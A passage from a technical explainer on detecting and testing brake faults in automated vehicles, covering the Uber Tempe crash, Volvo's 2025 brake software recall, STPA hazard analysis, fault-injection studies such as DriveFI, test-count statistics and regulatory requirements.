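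Waiting for more readings also delays the response to real faults. Ten readings take 0.9 seconds longer than one, which is all the time available in the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary queue. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, may never produce enough bad readings in a row to trigger the alarm. Triggering it after three bad readings out of any five would catch more of these faults but would also cause some extra false alarms.

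Most alarms can be false even when the check is good, because real faults are rare. If each car has a serious brake fault once in 100,000 hours, the fleet has one about every three days. With 11 false alarms a day, there are 36 for every real one, so a car that receives an alarm has only about a 3 per cent chance of having a real fault. Stopping at once is still worthwhile if ignoring a real fault would do more than 36 times the harm of a needless stop. That may be true on a quiet street but not on a busy motorway.

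Obstacle detection involves the same trade-off. In the San Francisco crash, about half a second passed between the woman landing in the lane and the software's first braking command. Exponent calculated that the car would have just avoided hitting her if it had braked the moment she landed, but concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have stopped in time. Koopman cites the delay as evidence in the wider debate over how to balance quick reactions against "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Software that brakes hard at every uncertain detection would react sooner to a person, but it would also brake hard for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

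Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by having the car respond mildly at first. In the example, 1,080 doubtful readings a day amount to about one per car every three days. Slowing slightly and leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead would hardly bother passengers if it happened that rarely, and the car would already be better placed to stop if further readings confirmed the fault.

A different kind of evidence can help more than repeated readings from the same sensor. Suppose false readings have a 90 per cent chance of repeating, and the software also checks an independent sensor that is wrong once in a thousand times. Requiring both sensors to indicate a fault would cut false alarms from 1,080 a day to about one, without waiting for more readings. But a real fault that only one sensor detects would raise no alarm. For example, a rule that required both the fluid pressure and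 the car's motion to look wrong would miss faded pads.

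## Failures between subsystems that each work, and how to design against them

A car can fail to brake even though every part works, if its designers combined the parts badly. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car with sound brakes killed a pedestrian after Uber had switched off one automatic braking system and restricted another. In 2025, Volvo recalled cars in which new software could disable otherwise sound brakes on a long descent.

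### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own automated driving system in a Volvo XC90 and was testing it on public roads with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died.

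The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inspected the brakes and found no defect that could have affected the car. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip either. The table gives the sequence of events from the system's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
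|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The class changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software classes her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The software predicts a collision, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
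| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after | 60 km/h | The operator brakes |

The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her class changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. As a result, it recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, but these faults do not explain why it then failed to brake.

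Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, a little over three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. The deceleration also could not change by more than 5 metres per second squared in each second, a limit on what engineers call jerk. Any situation that needed more than either limit counted as an emergency, and the software then followed a fixed procedure:

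1. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path.
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked.
3. If not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

Uber introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The last step is harder to defend, because the car would brake firmly if it could prevent a collision but only gently if it could just make the collision less severe.

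A rough calculation that ignores the brakes' own delay shows how much the limits would have weakened emergency braking. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at once within both limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, because the jerk limit lets deceleration reach just 6 metres per second squared in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. Uber later raised the jerk limit fourfold, which would have cut it to about 37 km/h.

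Uber relied on the operator to watch the road, with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and to step in when needed. But the software gave no signal when it began to withhold braking, and its alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her more slowly. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

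The car also had a second braking system, City Safety, which Volvo had installed at the factory. It could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake by itself. It was active when a person drove, but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one.

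Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors. City Safety responded to pedestrians only when the car was travelling at up to 69 km/h, and this car was travelling at about 70. Even so, the simulation is decent evidence that the disabled system would have helped.

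### Volvo's 2025 recall

The second case did not involve automated driving, but a driverless car could fail in the same way. Volvo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) that a faulty software change could stop the brake system in some of its plug-in hybrids and electric cars from building pressure, so that pressing the pedal did nothing.

Driving downhill for at least 90 seconds without touching the brake pedal triggered the fault if the car was in a mode that uses the drive motor to slow it. Volvo calls this B mode in its plug-in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in its electric cars. Drivers got no warning before the brakes stopped working, and the fault also affected the brake support functions. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none with injuries.

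In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 12 June 2025, Volvo traced the defect to version 3.5.14 of the brake control module's software, released on 25 April. Volvo received the first customer report 18 days after the release, and its engineers needed another 29 days to reproduce the fault. Volvo sent owners a safety notice the next day and launched the recall four days after that.

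The amended filing covers 11,469 vehicles in the United States, from model years 2020 to 2026, and Volvo estimated that all of them had the defect. InsideEVs had earlier reported 14,014 vehicles and a descent of 100 seconds. The remedy was new software that cars could download. Volvo advised owners not to drive and to turn off regenerative braking until their cars had the update. NHTSA said about 1,000 cars still lacked it on 15 July.

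At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, so a short test drive or a few stops on a flat track would not trigger the fault. A driverless car could easily meet the conditions on a long descent. Its planner would use the motors to hold the speed, which saves energy and brake pads, and might send no friction-brake command for minutes. During that time the car's motion would give no sign of a fault, as in the earlier case of a hose that bursts while the car is cruising.

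The first sign of the fault would be a braking request that produces no pressure. Software that compared braking requests with brake pressure could detect this within a few tenths of a second and use the drive motors and parking brake instead. Applying the friction brakes lightly every half minute would have revealed the fault earlier and might have prevented it, since it appeared only after a long period without braking.

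### Finding unsafe commands with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, the usual way to look for failures, starts with how each part or function can fail and traces the effects upwards. It can easily miss a conflict between two parts that both work. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), designers start from the accident they want to prevent and work out which commands, given or withheld, could lead to it.

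Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain the method for engineers who are using it on a real project for the first time. The causes it can uncover include software errors and human confusion, but also flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems, as Thomas (2020) lists them. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the boundary of the system.
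2. Draw the control structure, which shows what commands each controller sends and what feedback it receives.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that could create a hazard.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

For a driverless car's brakes, the loss might be a crash that injures somebody. Two hazards can lead to it. In hazard A, the car cannot stop within the clear road ahead. In hazard B, the car slows so sharply, or stops somewhere so dangerous, that the vehicle behind cannot avoid hitting it.

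The driving software sends a brake command to the brake controller, which sets the pressure at the wheels to slow the car. Pressure readings, wheel speeds and the brake controller's health message travel back. If the car also has a separate collision-avoidance system, that system sends its own commands to the brake controller, and the designers have to decide which one the controller should follow. In Tempe, the two companies saw this problem and solved it by removing one of the two command paths.

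The third step applies four questions to every command. In the table, they follow the four types of hazardous control action in Thomas (2013).

| Type | Example for the brake command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking while a person stands within the car's stopping distance | A |
| Given when not needed | Full braking on a clear motorway with a car close behind | B |
| Too early or too late | Braking begins when the obstacle is already nearer than the stopping distance | A |
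| Stopped too soon or held too long | The brakes release while the car is still closing on a queue, or stay on after the danger has passed and leave the car standing in a fast lane | A or B |

Whether a command is safe depends on the situation, so an analyst has to describe both. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a short guide in Japanese, shows the five-part form that Leveson and Thomas recommend: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. In its example, an aircraft's automatic brake provides a brake command during a normal take-off, although the same command would be correct after landing.

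For the driverless car, one of the contexts is the condition of the brakes. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example stops in 13.8 metres with healthy brakes and 27.6 metres with half its braking. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the software can wait almost half a second before braking when the brakes are healthy, but with half the braking the car can't stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

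The number of contexts grows quickly. Suppose the car is moving or stationary, the road ahead is clear or has an obstacle at 20 or 10 metres, the road behind is clear or occupied, and the brakes are healthy or at half strength. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 contexts, and asking about the four types of error in each gives 96 questions.

Many of the answers can be merged. Not braking is unsafe in all four contexts where the car is moving towards an obstacle 10 metres away, regardless of what is behind the car or the state of its brakes, so those four rows become one rule. At 20 metres, not braking is unsafe only if the brakes are weak, which gives a second rule.

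In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command or a safe command would have no effect. Thomas points out that accidents often happen when a controller's model of the thing it controls is wrong. For a brake command that is missing or comes too late, the scenarios might include these:

- The brake controller reports "normal" although the pads have faded, so the planner starts to brake too late.
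- The driving software delays its command to rule out a false alarm, as Uber's did.
- The designers of the driving software assumed that another system or a person would brake.
- The software sends the right command, but the brake controller builds no pressure, as in Volvo's recall.
- Two systems send different commands, and the brake controller follows the weaker one.

Each scenario leads to a requirement. The last one, for instance, requires a rule for which command takes priority. Listing scenarios is the least structured part of the method, and newcomers can get stuck on it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write them that should also make gaps easier to find.

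STPA doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong, so engineers still need failure rates to compare designs. Its results also depend on the contexts the analysts think of. They could easily overlook one like "the friction brakes have been idle for 90 seconds on a descent". An analyst who asked only whether the car was moving or stationary would probably have missed Volvo's defect.

### The US study of hydraulic brakes

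Becker and colleagues studied ordinary hydraulic brakes using STPA and two older methods. One of the older methods, a hazard and operability study, combines each function of the system with guide words such as "loss of function", "less than intended" and "locked function". For 23 functions, this produced 171 possible malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard.

Several of those malfunctions were in the protective functions themselves. All six malfunctions in fault detection and mitigation could cause a hazard, as could all five in the function that switches off anti-lock braking, traction control or stability control when they don't work properly. So could all seven malfunctions involving brake requests from other vehicle systems, such as adaptive cruise control.

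For STPA, the researchers extended the four types of unsafe command to six and merged contexts with a standard algorithm, as in the obstacle example. They identified 13 hazards with STPA and nine with the older method. After reconciling the two lists, they kept nine, including insufficient deceleration and complete loss of braking. The risk ratings ranged from a level that needs only normal quality management to ASIL D.

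Becker and colleagues derived the study's eight safety goals for the whole vehicle from these hazards. They then used STPA again, together with a failure mode effects analysis, to derive 198 functional safety requirements for the brake system and its components. They offer these as examples, not as official US requirements.

The two lists of hazards differ in a way that is relevant to Tempe. STPA separated hazards caused by badly resolved conflicts between commands from those caused by other electronic failures. The researchers treated the conflicts as special cases of unintended or insufficient braking and turning, and left the details to the requirements. That was reasonable for a list of hazards, but a designer who read only the nine headings would find no mention of competing commands.

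The study also leaves out most of what went wrong in the two cases. It assumes that other systems send correct brake requests and that the driver is not distracted, and it excludes vehicle automation and regenerative braking. A companion study for NHTSA covers some of this by analysing automated lane centring together with the steering and brakes it relies on. A robotaxi developer could use the 198 requirements as a starting point for the brake hardware, but would have to repeat the analysis for the complete car.

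### Cautions for designers

Designers should rank competing brake commands before connecting a second system that can send them. In a conventional car, according to Becker and colleagues, the brake controller weighs requests from other systems against the driver's pedal and sets a suitable pressure. A driverless car may receive requests from the planner, a collision-avoidance system and a backup computer. A workable ranking might be:

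1. The hardest braking request wins.
2. Anti-lock braking and stability control may still reduce or redistribute the force at single wheels, because a skidding car cannot steer properly.
3. A request for drive torque never overrides a request for braking.
4. A missing request does not count as a request for zero braking.

The fourth rule is easy to forget. If the planner has crashed and the receiver treats the missing signal as a command to release the brakes, the failed computer can cancel a braking command from a working one. The first rule also has a weakness, because a false alarm from the collision-avoidance system would always take priority, even on a motorway with a truck close behind. Designers could limit how hard that system may brake at high speed unless a second sensor also detects the obstacle. After the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo agreed on priorities that depend on the circumstances,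 which shows that the lack of a rule could be fixed.

Steering and brakes can also interfere with each other, because both can correct a skid. If each applies the full correction, the car turns twice as far as it should. Becker and colleagues therefore list coordination with the steering as one of the brake system's functions.

Developers should have a tested equivalent in place before switching off any protection. There was a case for disabling Volvo's City Safety, because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other and neither system had priority, so running both could have been dangerous. But Uber's own system had no emergency braking to soften a collision, and it paused for a second before any hard braking. The only replacement was the operator. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which removed another check. The NTSB found that disabling Volvo's systems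 without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing.

The comparison has to cover every situation that the old protection handled. For City Safety, one such situation was a pedestrian ahead when a collision could no longer be avoided, which Uber's system did not handle adequately. The same check applies when the car itself disables a protection. If a brake controller detects a fault and disables anti-lock braking, the planner needs to slow the car and keep its braking requests below the force that would lock the wheels. On a wet road, that force may be about half the usual maximum.

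A monitor gives weak protection if it shares its software, sensors or computer with the system it monitors. In the system that Becker and colleagues describe, the brake control module also checks the electronic brakes for faults. Volvo's defect was in the software of such a module, so the same faulty release could have affected both the braking and the check on it. That release would not have changed a separate program in the driving software that compares the requested braking with the brake pressure and the car's motion.

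Uber's one-second pause had a similar flaw, because the software that had wrongly predicted the woman's path for more than four seconds also had to verify the emergency. City Safety would have been a more independent check because it had its own radar, camera and software. Separate monitors cost more and can raise false alarms, so they are most useful for functions whose failure would leave the car unable to stop.

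No system should give up control of a moving car until another has taken it. Uber's driving system could switch itself off in two ways. If the car was about to leave its mapped area, the system warned the operator first and began to slow the car if nobody responded. After a sudden fault, such as a problem with data recording, it only sounded an alarm, leaving the car entirely dependent on an operator who might be looking elsewhere.

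The car had in fact disengaged on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash. The operator took three seconds to take over. At 72 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in that time. Pony.ai's test car, which hit a sign after its software shut down, had less than 2.5 seconds. With nobody in the seat, the handover has to be automatic:

1. The outgoing system asks its successor to take over.
2. The successor confirms that it is ready and is receiving valid sensor data.
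3. The outgoing system stops sending commands only after that confirmation.
4. If no confirmation arrives, the outgoing system brings the car to a stop itself.

These steps don't work if the outgoing system fails without warning, so the brake and steering controllers also need a stored stopping path like the one described earlier.

After each software update, developers should recheck the whole combination of systems, including those that did not change. The Brake Report traces Volvo's defect to an earlier recall, also carried out over the air, in which an update meant to fix one problem introduced a worse one. According to a Volvo Cars dealer bulletin, some older cars had the defect because they had received a replacement brake module. Since repairs can also change a car's software, a fleet operator needs a record of the software in each car.

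Suppose a robotaxi has five units that affect braking: the driving software's computer, the main and backup brake controllers, the motor controller and the battery controller. If each has two software versions in service, there are 32 possible combinations. Checking all of them after every release is a lot of work. It takes less work to approve a few combinations and prevent cars with any other combination from starting a driverless trip.

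An approval should also name the conditions it covers. After the crash, Uber shortened its one-second pause in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 72 km/h, the speed at which the Tempe car had been travelling.

Finally, the teams on each side of an interface should write down what they assume about the other. Becker and colleagues do this well. They list their main assumptions, such as that the tyres can transmit the braking force, and explain for each one which results would no longer apply, or what further analysis would be needed, if it were false. In the cases above, the assumptions would have looked like this:

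| Assumption | Where designers relied on it | What made it false |
|---|---|---|
| Only one system sends automatic brake commands | Volvo's brake module in 2018 | A second driving system in the same car |
| The person in the driver's seat is watching the road | Uber's emergency procedure | A phone streaming television |
| The brakes build pressure whenever the driver asks | Any car with version 3.5.14 | A long descent without braking |

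Live data can replace some assumptions, such as the available deceleration if the health message includes it. The others have to be written down, with the name of someone who must approve any change. If a planner is designed for brakes that take 0.2 seconds to build force, and they take 0.3 seconds with a supplier's new valve, every stop from 50 km/h will be 1.4 metres longer than planned. A written entry gives the supplier a reason to tell the software team before the part reaches the road.

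## How developers test that brake faults are caught

Developers deliberately cause brake faults to test whether a car detects them. In this method, called fault injection, engineers break or disturb one part of a working system, then record whether the car detects the problem, how long that takes and whether the car still stops safely. According to *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems*, ISO 26262 highly recommends the method.

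A tester has to choose the kind of fault, its location and the moment it begins. A brake pressure sensor, for example, can have a gain error (every reading is 10 per cent too high), an offset (every reading is 2 bar too high) or a reading stuck at one value. The tester then compares the faulty run with a "golden run", the same drive without the fault.

A test's result can depend on when the fault is injected. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), researchers delayed the signal from an accelerator pedal sensor on a test rig. The system tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated unacceptably from that of the fault-free run. Timing also matters for brake faults, because a burst hose may not affect the car's motion until the next braking request. Testers should therefore measure detection time both from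 the fault and from that request.

### Simulation, bench and track

In a simulator, an engineer can halve the car's braking by changing one number, run thousands of cases overnight and let the simulated car crash. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes tests of an autonomous racing car in which the team disabled satellite positioning and delayed other signals just as the car, at 270 km/h, began to overtake another at 220 km/h. The team lengthened one delay from 100 to 500 milliseconds. The paper also describes how to keep making the faults more severe until the car crashes.

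The same procedure would suit brakes. Engineers could remove 5 per cent of the braking force, then 10, then 15, and look for the smallest loss that the software detects and the smallest that causes a collision. The software has to detect any loss too large for the planner's margin to cover, which meant any loss above 20 per cent in the earlier example. But simulated pads fade exactly as the programmer wrote them to, so a detector built on the same assumptions will perform better in simulation than on real brakes.

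Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of a simulation with real equipment. For brakes, engineers mount the actual controller, pump, valves and calipers on a bench. A computer calculates how a car would move under the measured brake pressure and sends matching wheel-speed signals back to the controller. The engineers can open a bleed valve to create a leak, let air into a pipe or cut the power. *The Executable Digital Twin* (2022) describes a similar rig for a car with a motor in each wheel. One motor was real, and software simulated the other three and the rest of the car, because causing a short circuit or reversed torque in a complete car is dangerous and expensive.

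A bench gives realistic delays because a real pump has to move fluid. *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (Lengare, Yadav and Shiraskar, 2025) examines ways to automatically measure how long a control unit takes to detect a fault, including synchronising the clocks involved. A clock error of 50 milliseconds would be half the 0.1-second persistence time in the earlier example of a car approaching a queue.

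A computer still calculates the car's motion on such a bench. Unless the rig spins real discs and heats real pads, the computer has to use an assumed friction value, so the bench can test the check on piston travel but not the check that compares brake pressure with deceleration.

Only tests of a complete car on a closed track cover everything from the brake pads to the planning software. Engineers can fit a valve that cuts the pressure to one wheel, or heat the pads with repeated stops before the test. They can then check whether the detector works with real slopes, loads and the dip of the car's nose under braking. Each run takes minutes, and the pads have to cool before the next one so that every run starts with the brakes in the same condition. Engineers can't put a real pedestrian in front of the car, so they test the most dangerous situations only in simulation.

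### DriveFI

The best-known fault-injection study of complete driving software is *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a tool called DriveFI and tried it in simulation on two Level 4 systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

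| What the researchers corrupted | Result |
|---|---|
| Random calculations in the graphics processor, 2,400 runs | 1.9% changed the driving commands and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none caused a hazard |
| One software output, for one camera frame at a random moment | no hazards |
| One software output, for 10 to 100 frames in a row | a few hazards |
| One software output, for one frame at a moment chosen to do harm, 561 faults | 460 hazards |

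The software tolerated most errors because it recalculated its commands many times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. It also smoothed its commands and combined data from several sensors. When the researchers held the throttle too high for 30 frames, about four seconds, the software usually compensated by braking. In one Apollo run, the same fault came too late in the drive for the car to stop in time. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle software crashes and hangs.

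The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each quantity in the system influences the others, to find moments when a fault would be harmful. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For each frame of a golden run, the network predicted how one corrupted value would change the car's speed, position and direction a moment later, and the researchers used that prediction to calculate the stopping distance. They counted a fault as critical if the car could have stopped within the clear road before the fault but not after it.

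An Apollo drive had 2,400 frames, and the researchers had 41 kinds of fault to test in each, making 98,400 possible tests. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The network took less than four hours to pick out 561 critical faults from the 295,200 possible in three such drives, and simulating those 561 took about 54 hours. If the network's predictions were right, the software would have safely handled the rest, about 99.8 per cent of the total, but the team simulated only a small sample of them.

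Whether a fault was dangerous depended on the traffic around the car. The 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. In one drive, no other vehicle was ahead or behind in the car's lane, and no single fault was critical. In the other two, the critical moments came when the software first detected a pedestrian and when the car then began to brake. Bends were also dangerous if the software lost the lane markings and had no vehicle ahead to follow. About 95 per cent of the hazards were collisions involving a pedestrian.

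These results provide little information about worn or leaking brakes. DriveFI could set the brake command to zero or to its maximum, but the simulated brakes still applied whatever command they received, and the stopping distance assumed a fixed deceleration. A brake command that drops to zero for one frame adds at most about 2 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The damage from a burst hose persists, so its effects would be more like those of the long-lasting faults, and the car's usual remedy of braking harder might not work.

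### Newer studies and the shortage of brake faults

Other researchers have also deliberately chosen when to inject faults. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), a team injected 5,640 faults across five scenarios, using STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to decide when to trigger them. For comparison, they injected the same number of faults into the same variables at random times. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026), researchers searched for the errors in a neural network that would most distort its planned acceleration or steering. They ran 400 simulations of a car following another at 35 mph, including cases where it had to stop for an obstacle or where another vehicle cut in.

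Much recent work on fault testing focuses on sensors and computers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes an open-source toolkit that corrupts camera, laser and radar data at four levels, from mild to extreme. *FaultGene* covers bit errors, delayed sensor data and misaligned sensors. A similar public toolkit for brakes might simulate pads with 10, 25 or 50 per cent less friction, a booster limited to 40 bar and a slow leak.

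*DriveMCP* (2026) reduced the braking available to a simulated car and sent matching warnings, for an anti-lock brake fault and low tyre pressure, over the car's data network, while keeping the camera scene the same. A driver-assistance program that used the warnings recommended lower speeds and had fewer near-collisions. This is good evidence that a planner benefits from knowing about weak brakes. But because the researchers supplied the warnings along with the fault, the experiment didn't test whether the software could find the fault without them.

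Researchers have also injected faults into hardware to test a backup scheme for an automatic pressure-regulating valve in commercial vehicles. *Highly Redundant Safety Scheme and Its Experimental Validation* reports that the scheme diagnosed and managed the faults. *Applying Specialized System Analysis for Brake by Wire in Software Defined Vehicles* (Heil, Zuzga and Babul, 2025) describes a tool that analyses faults in a model of a brake-by-wire system while engineers are still comparing designs.

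Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025) found in *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators* that many programs for choosing fault tests can't be compared directly, partly because other researchers often can't reproduce the experiments.

### How many tests are enough

If a detector catches a share p of all faults, the chance that it catches all n independent test faults is pⁿ. With p at 0.99 and n at 299, that chance is just under 5 per cent, so a detector that catches 99 per cent of faults or fewer is unlikely to catch all 299. Catching all 299 test faults therefore supports a detection rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

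| Detection rate to support, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If each run takes ten minutes, 299 track tests take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500. The detector also has to be much better than the claim being tested. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests, it can miss only about one fault in 28,000.

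The calculation treats each test as an independent draw from the faults the car will meet. If a simulator gives the same result every time, running one fault 3,000 times counts as one test, so engineers have to vary the size of the fault, the speed, the load and the slope. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also treats each run as a pass or a fail. It spreads its scenarios over the driving conditions, adds runs where the risk is highest, and links every scenario to the malfunctions it tests.

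A total can also hide how few tests covered one kind of fault. If 290 of 300 injected faults are burst hoses and ten are faded pads, detecting all of them supports a 99 per cent detection rate for that mixture, but only about 74 per cent for faded pads alone. The result doesn't cover kinds of fault that the engineers left out. Three thousand successful tests with leaks and broken wires would have been no evidence about Volvo's 2025 defect, which appeared only after a long descent without braking.

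Tests with faults also can't measure false alarms, because a detector that always reports a fault would pass them all. Testers therefore need many hours of fault-free driving as well. Driving 30,000 hours without a false alarm supports a rate below one in 10,000 hours. The 3,000-car fleet in the earlier example covers that in a day, so the detector could run in the background on ordinary trips before anyone lets it stop a car.

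### Proving the switch to a backup

The number of possible fault combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. A system with 30 parts has 435 possible pairs of failures and 4,060 possible groups of three. The student racing team described in *Winning Through Simplicity* tested the start-up check of its emergency brake against a simulation of the air circuit. The check found every single-part failure in the model and most failures of up to three parts, but testing all the combinations was infeasible.

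Formal verification instead checks every sequence of events that a model allows. Fu and colleagues used it on their layered monitoring design. Tobias Schmid of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues there and at BMW applied it to BMW's system for highly automated driving in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*.

The BMW system has two channels, each able to drive the car, with duplicate brakes and steering. Seven control programs on separate units exchange messages about whether each is ready, active or passive. If one reports a failure or stops sending messages, the others must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Depending on the fault, the car stays on its main channel, or the backup computer takes over and uses either the main brakes and steering or the backup ones. The car must never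 switch back and forth between them.

Schmid and colleagues checked 48 single failures and all 2,256 ordered pairs of them. Order matters because some responses, such as emergency braking, may depend on which failure came first. Checking the pairs took seven days on an ordinary computer. They also deliberately put errors into the model to make sure the program would report a violation.

The researchers found one sequence that the designers had not specified. If a data network recovered from a failure at a particular moment, two operating modes became active at once. The researchers called this a theoretical failure, and a track test would have been unlikely to produce it because the timing was so specific. In a braking system, two sets of commands could then compete for control, so finding the fault before the cars reached customers justified a week of computing.

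The proof covers only what is in the model, which leaves out several things:

- **The kind of fault.** Power cuts, computer failures and broken wires all appear as a lost signal. The model relies on other analyses to show that a unit with a dangerous fault shuts itself down.
- **Undetected faults.** Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected failure in normal operation can lead directly to loss of the system. Like the model that Fu and colleagues checked, theirs has no response to faded pads that no check detects.
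- **Exact timing.** In the model, all the control programs take their steps together, whereas real units run on separate clocks. The researchers let failures begin at any moment to make up for this, but engineers still have to measure the 200 milliseconds on real hardware.
- **Three or more failures.** The team stopped at two, in line with ISO 26262.

Formal methods can also help choose which faults to test. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) proposes describing a car-following simulation in a form that a logic solver can search. The solver would narrow down the faults worth testing, and engineers would then run those in the full simulator.

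### What developers publish

Waymo's 2020 paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describes requirements for the brakes and steering with and without faults. Waymo checks these requirements with hardware-in-the-loop and closed-course tests, then validates them on closed courses and in the field. The passage on braking and steering doesn't include the number of tests, the faults injected or the share that the car caught. By then, Waymo had driven 20 million miles in self-driving mode on public roads, 74,000 of them without a driver. Brake failures are rare in ordinary driving, so these miles can't replace tests with injected faults.

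Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, reports in *Capability spotlight fault management* that its trucks complete "dozens" of fault-injection tests a day on public roads, with an operator on board. The truck has to respond to the fault by pulling over, and the operator then drives it back onto the highway. In a demonstration reported by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and pulled over by itself. Aurora had first tested the system extensively in simulation. In a later post, *Capability spotlight*, Aurora reported that the truck could also merge back into traffic without help.

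At 30 tests a day, the company could test each of 20 kinds of fault 300 times in 200 days, enough to support a 99 per cent detection rate for every kind if the system caught every fault. But Aurora's *Leading with safety the core principles of self driving safety* gives a blocked laser sensor and a damaged radar as its examples, not weak brakes. If testers inject a fault by sending the software a message that the brakes have failed, they test whether the truck pulls over properly, but not whether the software would have detected the failure.

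Torc, another driverless-truck developer, describes redundant braking and steering, along with a system that matches each detected fault to a response, such as pulling off the road after a sensor fails. Torc puts avoiding danger to other road users ahead of completing the trip. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly makes failing safely one of its principles and assigns the response to a fault management system.

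Published detection rates for brake faults are hard to find, for both robotaxis and trucks. Companies may have good results that they keep private, since test records can reveal how a system works. Still, a developer could publish a short table without revealing much. For each kind and size of brake fault, it would list the number of tests, the number of misses and the longest detection time. It would also list the false alarms in fault-free driving. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had tested faded pads as thoroughly as cut wires.

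## What regulators require

The US brake standard requires a warning lamp for certain faults, but the lamp is meant for a person, not the driving software. The standard does not require developers to measure how many injected brake faults their cars detect, or to publish the results. Rules written for automated driving also cover the software's response, but mostly in general terms, and the manufacturer has to show that its design is good enough.

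| Rule | What the car must detect | Whom it must tell | What it must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brake standard, FMVSS 135 | seven listed conditions | the driver | nothing specified |
| Proposed US amendment (2026) for cars without a pedal | the same, apart from an applied parking brake | people in every seat | nothing specified |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping with a driver on standby | failures in the system and the vehicle | the driver | ask the driver to take over, or stop by itself |
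| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | malfunctions in the ADS and the vehicle | occupants and any operator | stop if it can't drive safely, allowing for the braking that remains |

### The warning lamp in the US standard

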